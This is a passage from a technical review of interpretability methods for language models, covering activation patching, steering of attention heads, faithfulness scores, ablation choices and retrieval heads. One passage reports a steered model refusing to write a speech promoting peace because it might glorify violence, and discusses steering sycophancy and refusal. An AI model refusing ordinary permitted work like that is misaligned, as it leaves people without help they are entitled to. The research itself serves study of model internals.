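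As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same size, and 20.7% of these patches still led to the right answer. Most successes therefore depended on what the vector contained, but this doesn't show whether the vector supplied part of the solution or prompted the model to start reasoning. Copying a vector from the reasoning for a different problem would help distinguish these possibilities, as Qian and Scherrer did with translations of different sentences.

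### A probability score and the answer that follows

Mehrafarin and colleagues also measured each patch with a one-token score. If p is the probability of the model's original answer token before the patch and p̃ is its probability afterwards, the patch effect is

$$PE = \frac{p - \tilde{p}}{\tilde{p}}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a patch effect of 17. Patching affects the score and the written answers at roughly the same depths, with stronger effects in the middle and late layers than in the early ones.

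The change in probability and the rate of right answers agree less well on which reasoning tokens matter. Patches from numbers changed the probability less than patches from other kinds of token. Yet in Llama, patches from numbers outside any calculation led to the right answer 32.3% of the time, about twice the rate for punctuation (16.1%). Many of these numbers were the final answer itself, which may explain the higher rate.

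The patch effect measures how far the model moves away from its original answer, whether or not it moves towards the right one. Between 6% and 11% of Llama's patches, depending on the part of the reasoning they came from, made the model write nothing. Such a patch can score highly because it can greatly reduce the probability of the original answer. These comparisons use averages over groups of patches. A correlation across individual patches would test more directly whether the one-token score predicts what the model writes next.

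### Recovery during steering

Sometimes a model's output recovers from an intervention that is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they added a direction for an unrelated concept to the residual stream. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer.

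Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of steered replies. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These figures exclude replies that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone could prompt a restart by giving the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies to the same model without steering. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered ones. Reading its own off-topic text can therefore be enough to make the model restart, and continued steering seems to make recovery harder. These restarts differ from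 the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate before the model has written anything.

The corrected text also helps the model stay on the subject while steering continues. Across 447 episodes, steered text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when the model started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may partly reflect selection, since they chose episodes in which the model had already corrected itself but did not filter the comparison passages this way.

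The prompt strongly affects how often the model recovers. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in about 4% of replies. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of replies and recovered in 14.8%. A metric applied only to the opening of these replies would count the steering as successful even when the model later recovered.

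## Ranking components by the likelihood of a whole response

A metric that scores only the start of a response misses later effects, so some researchers score complete responses. They choose two fixed responses, usually one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, then patch a component and measure how much the relative probability of the two changes. Teacher forcing keeps the computation manageable, but the score only measures the probability of those two texts, and the patched model might generate neither.

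### Numbers with more than one digit

The simplest case is an answer with only one correct wording, such as a number. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B on reading the height of one bar in a chart and returning only an integer. Each chart has an altered copy with a different correct answer, for example one where the bar's height differs by one axis tick. The patch copies activations from a run on the original chart into a run on the altered one. The restoration score R measures how much of the original margin between the two answers' sequence log-probabilities the patch recovers, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Patching the part of the image around the bar's changed top gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, even though the body covers about twice as many image tokens.

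The same score can also show how information moves through the model. In another experiment, the altered chart swaps two entries in the legend, so the prompt refers to a different bar. Restoring the legend's activations in an early layer gave Qwen an R of 0.97. R fell to 0.54 when the activations at the series name in the prompt were also reset, in a deeper layer, to their values from the altered chart. Resetting the activations at the category name instead lowered R only to 0.93. Much of the legend's effect on the complete number therefore depends on the activations at the series name.

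A margin between two answers can rise even if a third answer is more probable than both. One test addresses this with charts that combine two bar heights with two axis scales, which gives four possible answers. The patch takes the height from one chart and the scale from another and inserts both into a third, so the right answer is a number that is correct for neither donor chart. The patch succeeds only if that number has a higher sequence log-probability than the other three. Patches succeeded in 91% of cases for Qwen and 99.6% for InternVL. Qwen's average R was 0.80, so a patch can fall well short of full restoration and still change which answer the model prefers.

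These experiments patch regions of the image and positions in the prompt, so they don't rank attention heads. They also include only charts that both models read correctly.

### Two prompts and two long responses

In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads by their effect on the likelihood of texts such as poems and critiques, even though these have no single correct wording. Their method, GCM, starts from pairs of nearly identical prompts that lead to different kinds of response.

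| Behaviour | Difference between the prompts | Original response | Contrast response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One token, different in each pair | Helpful answer | Refusal |
| Sycophancy | "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" | Flattering critique | Harsher critique |
| Verse | "Respond in prose" or "Respond in verse" | Prose | Verse |

Each behaviour has 50 pairs. The models are SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, all trained to follow instructions. Each model generates its own 128-token responses without random sampling.

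A first-token metric would be awkward here, as the haiku critiques show. In one example, the model's usual reply begins "The haiku you've shared is a beautiful", and the steered reply begins "While the haiku you've shared does evoke". A first-token metric would compare "The" with "While", and neither word has much to do with flattery.

Let p_o and r_o be the original prompt and response, and r_c the contrast response. To score a head, GCM runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the head's activation z with z_c, its activation on the contrast prompt. The score, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call the indirect effect, is

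$$IE(z) = \log P(r_c \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o, z \leftarrow z_c)$$

In the verse task, a head scores high if patching in only its activation from the "verse" prompt makes the poem more likely relative to the prose answer, even though the prompt still asks for prose.

Unlike the chart score, this formula doesn't subtract the value for the unpatched model. That value is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change their order. Suppose the unpatched difference is −80 and three heads score −80, −74 and −79. Subtracting the baseline gives effects of 0, 6 and 1, and the second head ranks first either way. Averaging over the 50 pairs doesn't change this, because each pair's baseline is the same for all heads. The raw scores can still be misleading, because a head with no effect scores −80, and ranking by absolute value would put it above the head that matters most.

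The gradient version of GCM is attribution patching applied to the same two responses:

$$IE(z) \approx (z_c - z_o) \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[\log P(r_c \mid p_o) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o)\big]$$

with the gradient taken at z_o, the head's activation on the original prompt. The first version of the paper prints the activation difference the other way round, which would reverse the ranking if someone followed it literally. Because a gradient estimates a change, this version leaves out the baseline automatically, so its scores are comparable with the patching scores in order but not in size.

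The third version knocks the head out instead of giving it a new activation.

### How well the rankings steer

To test the rankings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the highest-ranked heads and let the models write. They compared GCM with choosing heads at random and with linear probes, which rank heads by how well their activations distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They steered in three ways:

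- **Difference in means** adds the average difference between a head's activations on the contrast and original prompts.
- **Mean steering** overwrites the head with its average activation on the contrast prompts.
- **ReFT** learns an intervention from examples of the desired responses.

For each combination of model, behaviour and steering method, the experiments tested ten strengths and twelve shares of the heads, from 1% to 100%. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it got full marks for showing the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a single human annotator on 82% to 95% of examples, depending on the question.

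The first row of the table gives the average success rate across all models, behaviours, steering methods and settings. The other two rows give results for the verse task on SOLAR.

| | Patching | Gradient | Knockout | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SOLAR, verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

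Whole-response likelihoods clearly carry some information about which heads to steer, since patching beats random choice by 13 percentage points. This gap would be slightly wider without the settings that steer every head, where all five methods choose the same heads. The gradient version does just as well as patching with much less compute.

Knockouts did no better than random choice overall. An earlier workshop abstract by the same researchers, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025), had reported that all their variants beat the baselines. One possible reason for the weak result is that a knockout brings in nothing from the contrast prompt. If a head does little when the prompt asks for prose but a lot when it asks for verse, removing it from the prose run will have little effect.

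The two SOLAR rows use the same rankings of heads, but patching does much better than probes with one steering method and much worse with the other. So the success rates depend on both how good the ranking is and how well the chosen heads suit the steering method. Each steering method had 18 comparisons, and at least one version of GCM significantly beat the baseline in 94% of them with difference in means, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT.

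Averages over many settings can also hide good results. With the gradient ranking and mean steering, SOLAR's average on the verse task was 0.10, but its best setting, which steered 7% of the heads, reached 0.88. A high average mostly means that a ranking works without careful tuning. The overall significance tests give p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁵³, but they probably overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of settings as separate observations when many differ only in strength or in the number of heads.

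Several other results make it harder to say that the ranking found the right heads:

- Steering a random 3% of the heads was enough to remove sycophancy in every response on the original dataset.
- Steering all the heads at once, without scaling up the vector, sometimes worked as well as steering the selected ones.
- On new datasets, success ranged from 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse.
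- The smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest drops on MMLU, the general knowledge test, while steering all heads weakly did little harm.

The drops on MMLU may be related to steering strength. Most of the best settings for a small set of heads multiplied the steering vector by at least five, and steering a few heads that strongly could disrupt their other functions. Steering all heads had drawbacks too, as it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant.

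Verse is better evidence for the ranking than sycophancy, because steering randomly chosen heads rarely produced verse. The refusal results depend on a fairly loose definition of refusal, since the judge only had to decide whether the steered response was more hesitant than the original. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues mention that some responses began hesitantly but still answered the request. In one clear refusal, the steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace because the text might seem to glorify violence.

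Steering success tests a ranking only indirectly. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes manipulating a behaviour from correctly identifying its cause.

### The comparison with a one-token ranking

None of these baselines ranks heads by a single-token metric. The first version of the paper leaves to future work whether the best places to steer are the same for single tokens and long responses. The abstract of the April 2026 revision mentions only probe-based baselines. GCM's advantage over random heads therefore doesn't show that scoring 128 tokens is better than scoring one. A first-token ranking might have picked many of the same heads, especially for refusal.

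Scoring a whole response also gives the score for its first token, so someone repeating the experiment could rank the heads once by the first-token score and once by the whole-response score, then steer both sets of heads in the same way.

*COMPASS* (2026) covers the other half of this comparison, choosing heads by their effect on the first generated token and testing them on maths answers. It estimates which opening tokens are more likely to come before a correct answer and which before a wrong one, then ranks heads by how well their contribution to the logits matches that pattern, rather than by a simple comparison of two words. In terms of the earlier identity for behaviour rates, this uses an estimate of b(t), the chance of success after each opening token, to decide which changes in the first token matter.

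Steering the top heads improved accuracy in three models on several sets of short-answer maths problems. The steered models began to derive an answer instead of stating one immediately, and chain-of-thought prompting used three to four times as many tokens to reach the same answers. The patches that got Llama and Qwen to write out solutions worked similarly. First-token metrics may do well here because the opener determines whether the model reasons at all. Kim and No found that the opener has little effect on accuracy when every response is already a worked solution, so first-token metrics would give much less information for ranking heads in that case.

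Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, also extended activation patching to several tokens, to study how steering produces refusals. They found that different steering methods rely on interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. This finding concerns the circuits that steering acts through, while Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied where to steer and how strongly. The two results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, even though the heads that worked best in the SOLAR experiments depended on the steering method.

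### Learning a circuit from complete outputs

Ranking heads one at a time can miss components that only matter together, like the five heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) avoid this in *Circuit Compositions* by choosing all of a circuit's components at once. They trained a 58-million-parameter model to edit strings of symbols. Its ten operations include copying a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and "echo", which repeats the last symbol.

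To find the circuit for an operation, they gave each activation zᵢ in the attention and MLP layers a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, and replaced the activation with a mixture of its normal value and its average value z̄ᵢ:

$$m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\bar{z}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the number that training adjusts. Training minimises

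$$L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term measures how far the circuit's output distributions are from the full model's. Like Sun's next-token patching, it compares whole distributions over the vocabulary instead of the probabilities of two chosen answers. The second term penalises circuits that keep many activations. β increases during training and pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

The resulting circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the model's activations and reproduced its outputs well on their own tasks, with faithfulness between 0.90 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mondorf and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other operations. The table shows the results for the copy circuit, where exact match is the share of outputs that are entirely correct.

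| Task given to the copy circuit | Faithfulness, all tokens | Faithfulness where the tasks differ | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.94 | – | 0.99 |
| Echo | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Swap | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The average over all tokens overstates how much the copy circuit contributes to swapping, because most symbols stay where they are in a swap and copying gets them right. At the positions where a swap differs from a copy, the circuit's faithfulness is almost zero. The 16% of exact matches may come from problems that apply the swap twice, which restores the original string.

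Long answers in ordinary language have the same problem. A correct and an incorrect maths solution may share nearly all their words, so averaging over all of them hides the number that makes one wrong. Mondorf and colleagues could pick out the decisive positions because they knew the rule behind every output, but for an explanation or a refusal, a researcher would have to decide which tokens count.

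A good whole-sequence score doesn't guarantee a unique set of components either. When Mondorf and colleagues replaced ablated activations with zero instead of their average, they got different circuits. For copying, only 19% of the activations that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave the same circuit, so random variation in training doesn't explain the difference. Circuit size also depends on λ. Increasing λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² shrank the copy circuit from 30% of the activations to 2% and lowered its faithfulness from 0.999 to 0.23.

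Learning circuits this way also takes a lot of compute. Training the original model took about 12 GPU-hours, while finding the circuits took about 4,700, including failed runs and the search for good settings.

### Length, wording and the text so far

A sequence log-probability gives every token's change the same weight, whether or not the token matters to the behaviour. For example, patching one head might raise the probability of the decisive token in a 128-token response from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the log-probability. Patching another head might raise the log-probability of each of the other 127 tokens by 0.02, which adds about 2.5 in total, so the second head ranks higher. That ranking could be right for verse, where the behaviour is spread over the whole text, but it would be wrong if the decisive token were the answer to a maths problem.

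Comparing responses of different lengths biases the score. If a patch damages the model and lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, a 128-token answer loses 6.4 and a 60-token refusal loses 3.0. The score then moves 3.4 towards refusal, even if the patched model is no more likely to refuse. Using responses of equal length, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do, removes this bias. Length matters even for short numbers. If the score leaves out the token that ends the answer, "4" can never score lower than "42", because every answer that begins "42" also begins "4".

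Another option is to divide by response length. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) does this in an objective for training steering interventions, averaging the difference between two output distributions over all the tokens of a response. Dividing removes the bias from uniform damage, but it makes each token of a short response count for more than each token of a long one. It doesn't change the ranking when all responses have the same length.

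The choice of reference wording can also mislead. For example, a model might answer a question in prose with probability 0.6 and otherwise write poem A or poem B, each with probability 0.2. A researcher uses the prose answer and poem A as the two reference responses. Patching one head makes the model always choose A over B, while patching another makes both poems slightly more likely.

| Patch | Prose | Poem A | Poem B | Chance of verse | Change in score |
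|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| First head | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Second head | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The first head ranks higher although it has no effect on how often the model writes verse. Averaging over many prompts helps, because a head that favours the reference poem for one question may work against it for another. It doesn't help if all the reference poems have something else in common, such as short rhyming lines, because a head that promotes short lines would score well every time. Bao's objective is less sensitive to individual words, since it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but it still follows the wording of one response from token to token.

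The text the model has already read can distort the score in two opposite ways. After a few lines of a poem, even a model that was asked for prose will probably predict another line of verse, so a patch may have little effect after the opening. Suppose a patch raises the probability of the poem's first token from 0.01 to 0.5 and the second from 0.5 to 0.6, and has no effect on the rest. The first token then accounts for 96% of the total change in log-probability. Ranking heads by the complete response would give nearly the same order as ranking them by the first token, but would take more compute.

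In the opposite case, a head gets credit for text that the patched model would almost never generate. Suppose a patch leaves the poem's first token at a probability of 0.001 but raises the log-probability of each of the next 127 tokens by 0.1. The patched model will still almost never begin the poem, but teacher forcing supplies the first token, so the score rises by 12.7, far more than in the previous example.

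Adding up the log-probabilities hides whether the change comes from the first few tokens or the rest. Reporting the two separately would show this, and also whether the same heads help a poem begin and keep it going.

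## Testing components and circuits on generated text

A ranking of components is a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter. Researchers usually test it by keeping the highest-ranked components, ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The standard tests still measure only the prediction of one token, so a circuit can get an excellent score without having to generate a sentence.

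### Faithfulness and its summary scores

Faithfulness puts the result on the same 0-to-1 scale as a patching score. Let Y_full be the intact model's average outcome, such as its logit difference. Y_none is the outcome when every candidate component takes its value from a corrupted prompt, and Y_k is the outcome when only the top k components keep their normal values. Then

$$F(k) = \frac{Y_k - Y_{\text{none}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{none}}}$$

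If the three values are 3, −1 and 2, F is 0.75. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely.

Because F depends on the size of the circuit, *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, measures it at many sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model difference (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR suits researchers looking for the part of the model that does the task well, while CMD suits those who want a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. For example, if F is 0.5 for half of the sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as if F were 1 at every size, but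 CMD is 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, describes a later community comparison of methods based on the benchmark.

The choice of summary can change which circuit looks better. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of heads for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. It adds a third summary, the circuit recognition score (CRS), which caps F at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more.

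| Faithfulness curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the behaviour with very few heads | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Stays at zero until about 1% of heads, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

All these scores have the limits of Y. The tasks in *MIB* include the Mary and John sentences and multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one name or one letter. A faithfulness of 1 on such a task means the circuit matches the model's average score for that token. The circuit may still score the token higher than the model does on some prompts and lower on others, and it may give quite different probabilities to words outside the scored pair.

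Small differences also accumulate in longer text. If a circuit chose the same token as the full model 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 200-token answer exactly only 13% of the time. An answer doesn't have to match word for word to count as the same refusal or the same solution, but a single-token faithfulness score doesn't measure how far the text would drift. The formula can be applied to whole answers, though, by setting Y to the share of generated answers that show the behaviour.

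### The choice of ablation

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers have to make in every such test.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, sparse features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection, one path from input to output |
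| Replacement value | Value from another prompt, average, zero, random noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Destroy the behaviour in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set of components | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One study compared seven earlier ones and found that no two had made the same six choices about how to ablate a model. When it varied these choices on known circuits, changes that seemed insignificant had a large effect on the scores. The study concludes that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. If activations outside the Mary and John circuit are replaced with averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to pick the right name. If they are replaced with zeros, it would also have to work out that a name belongs there.

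This sensitivity also affects comparisons between methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that their software reports six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score because a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Generated text makes two of the choices harder. Values from another run no longer line up with the text, so averages are the practical option. The researcher also has to decide which components belong to the circuit at positions that didn't exist in the original study. Suppose a circuit includes head 9.9 only at the last token of the prompt. Keeping that head active for the next 200 tokens lets the circuit use it at more positions than in the original test. Ablating it there may make the text incoherent because it removes a component that nobody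 had examined at those positions.

### Components that can replace each other

Scoring components one at a time gives wrong results when one can take over from another, as the backup heads for the Mary and John task do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so a simple test of what would have happened without Suzy's throw implies that she made no difference. The test gives the right answer if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything.

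Holding some later components at their normal values while patching an earlier one stops those later components from compensating. Without this precaution, patching GPT-2 small's primary name movers had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of components to hold fixed, the primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

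There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so a method called JuntaLearner learns which ones to try. It gives each head an adjustable weight, draws sets of heads according to those weights, patches each set and raises the weights of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, which helps find heads that matter only in combination, and shrink during training.

They evaluated the rankings on five tasks in each of three models. They measured faithfulness, "kill" (the loss when they patch the circuit itself) and "net" (which subtracts the average damage to other tasks). The table gives the average CRS for each measure.

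| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the new method is on average barely better than patching heads individually. The tuned results are higher partly because they use the best setting found for each score. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97. Training on sets helped in all three models. Holding later components fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the net score in Qwen3. So although this step corrected the order of the name movers, it didn't generally improve the scores.

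These experiments measure the logit difference at the last position, so they capture only compensation inside a forward pass. A model that writes an answer can also compensate through its text, as Gemma-4-26B did when it used written reasoning to make up for the missing relational heads. Teacher forcing, which prevents this by fixing the words, is appropriate for finding out what a head contributes to the model's usual answer. Predicting what the model will do without the head requires free generation, because the compensation is part of the effect.

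### Retrieval heads in short generated answers

Some researchers have used scores for individual tokens to choose components, then tested the choice on text the model generates. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, did this for heads that find information in a long context. They used the NoLiMa benchmark, which hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in up to 5,000 tokens of other text. The question doesn't repeat the needle's wording. If the needle is that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, the question might be who lives in Paris.

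Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the token the model is about to copy. That fails here, because a head may read "Eiffel Tower" and push the model towards "Yuki". The new method, LOCOS, measures the push. For a head that attends to position j with weight a_j, it calculates the direct contribution to the logit of answer token y:

$$\phi_j = a_j \, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here v_j is the value vector at that position, W_O converts the head's output into a change in the residual stream, and u_y converts the residual stream into the logit of y. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. In an illustrative calculation by Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", while the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head scores 4.7 − 0.23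 = 4.47 for this token. The head's final score is the average over the correct answer tokens in all the prompts that the model answered well enough.

This measures the head's direct contribution without any patching, but like a single-token metric, it uses the logits from one step at a time. To test it, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads throughout each run while the model answered 800 new questions. They ablated each head by replacing its query with an average one, so its attention no longer depended on the current token's content. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

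| Fifty heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.401 |
| Top LOCOS heads | 0.000 |
| Same method, but with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Heads that copy tokens in literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| Heads that copy tokens in NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating up to 50 random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Ablating the LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models tested. Accuracy on simple arithmetic and memorised facts stayed near its original level.

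Removing heads that raise an answer's logit will naturally make the answer less likely, so the test could be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which contribute to the answer's logit mainly from text outside the needle. The answers hardly changed. The source of a head's contribution evidently matters, so adding up each head's contribution to the answer's logit would not have been enough to identify the important heads.

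The result is good evidence that scores for individual tokens can identify heads that matter in generated answers, but the answers are only two to five tokens long. A ROUGE-L of zero doesn't show whether the model named the wrong person or wrote gibberish. The results on arithmetic and memory questions are evidence against general damage, but questions such as "What is 47 + 23?" don't require reading a long context. Asking the same questions after 5,000 tokens of unrelated text would show whether the ablation specifically affects retrieval or makes it hard for the model to handle any long input.

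Ablating the LOCOS heads also lowers accuracy on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Across six models and these two benchmarks, ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve cases. Ablating heads chosen for literal copying caused larger drops on MuSiQue in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B.

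Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by ordinary activation patching in two models, using the logit difference at the first answer token. Of the ten heads that LOCOS ranked highest, only two were in the patching top ten for Qwen3-8B, and three for Gemma-3-12B. This overlap is far more than chance, since two random lists of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.09 heads on average, but the methods still disagree about most of the top heads even though both score the answer token. They agree better on depth, since both place most of their top ten in the upper layers, although LOCOS also picks several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B that patching does not. Redundancy may explain the disagreement, since it can hide a head's role from patching but not from LOCOS. Gema and colleagues do not report ablating the heads that patching ranked highest, so it is unclear which list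 matters more for the written answers.

### From a missing word to a conversation

In *Conversations*, Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wanted Llama-3.1-8B to sound more supportive and talk more openly about feelings in dialogue. They chose where to intervene by using attribution patching on short prompts with one missing word. The empathy prompt, "The floods destroyed entire villages. That's", should continue with "devastating". In the corrupted version, a child has died in a protest and the expected word is "fine".

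They chose layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for disclosure. They calculated steering vectors from contrasting texts, such as a sympathetic reply and a coldly rational one, and added them at the last 15 tokens of prompts taken from text-message conversations. Most measured changes were small. For emotional support, the average score rose from 0.125 to 0.135 for words associated with joy, from 0.230 to 0.249 for positive words, and from 0.057 to 0.063 for words associated with fear. First-person pronouns became more common in both tasks.

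The experiment shows that steering those layers changes the wording of replies. Niranjan and colleagues assume that a layer which affects the choice of "devastating" is also a good place to make a conversation supportive. Testing this would require the same steering at other layers, with the strength tuned separately for each, and they report no such comparison. The choice of layers is uncertain even for predicting the missing word. The two prompts describe different events, so patching between them mixes the effects of subject and tone. Attribution patching also estimates the effects of whole-layer outputs poorly, as Nanda found when comparing its estimates with real patches.

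In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) make a stronger claim about the link between finding components and steering them. They run two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model without any question and record how the activations differ. They count a head as part of the circuit if its response to the actual prompts lines up with that difference. They then steer at heads identified this way, using directions taken from words for the desired quality. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered responses, compared with 53.1% when they only instructed the model to express it.

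They take the success of steering as confirmation that the directions reflect real computational structure. Outperforming an instruction shows that steering is effective, but not that the chosen heads were necessary for the effect. Testing that requires a comparison with the same intervention at other heads.

### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers studying fact editing have already run into this problem. Early work used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject with noise, to locate factual recall in MLP layers at the end of the subject. Editing weights in those layers could make a model state a different fact, which seemed to confirm the location.

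*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers that causal tracing picks out. Tracing gave essentially no indication of which MLP layer was best to edit to replace a fact, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. The paper also tested other versions of the task, including erasing a fact, and in one of them tracing results were related to edit success. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

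Causal tracing may still be right about where the intact model recalls facts, since an edit can change recall at many points in the model, and the best point depends on the editing method. But a successful edit can't confirm a location. Wang and Veitch (2025) made the same argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using an optimisation method to find the best possible edit at each location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as training the whole model.

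*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly defends localisation. It distinguishes components chosen for their effect on the output from components that look up the fact in an earlier step. Edits restricted to the lookup components were more robust to changes in the question or answer format, and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. Good localisation can therefore improve an edit, but the benefit may appear only in tests that go beyond the original prompt and answer. This is a particular problem for single-token metrics, because they select components by their effect on the output in one fixed format.

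Similarly, successful steering at a location shows that the behaviour can be controlled from there. But when steering random heads or all heads at once works just as well, as it did in some of the sycophancy experiments of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, success is almost no evidence of which heads normally produce the behaviour.

### A direct comparison of the rankings

No published study appears to rank the same components by both a single-token score and their effect on generated text, though existing tools make the experiment feasible. The following design uses the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 200 prompts for one behaviour, such as refusal, and holds back more prompts for the final test. The numbers are illustrative.

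1. **Use one intervention throughout.** Replace a head's output with its average over similar prompts and responses, starting at the last prompt token and continuing for the whole response. If the intervention changed between rankings, it would be impossible to separate its influence from that of the metric.
2. **Rank the heads three times.** The first ranking uses the change in a first-token margin. The second uses the change in the sequence log-probability of a refusal minus that of an equally long helpful answer, both written by the intact model. The third uses the change in the share of sampled responses that are refusals.
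3. **Compare the rankings.** Calculate rank correlations over all heads and count how many heads the top 20s share. Two random top 20s would share 20²/1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads.
4. **Test the top heads together.** On the held-back prompts, ablate the top 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads from each ranking and let the model write.

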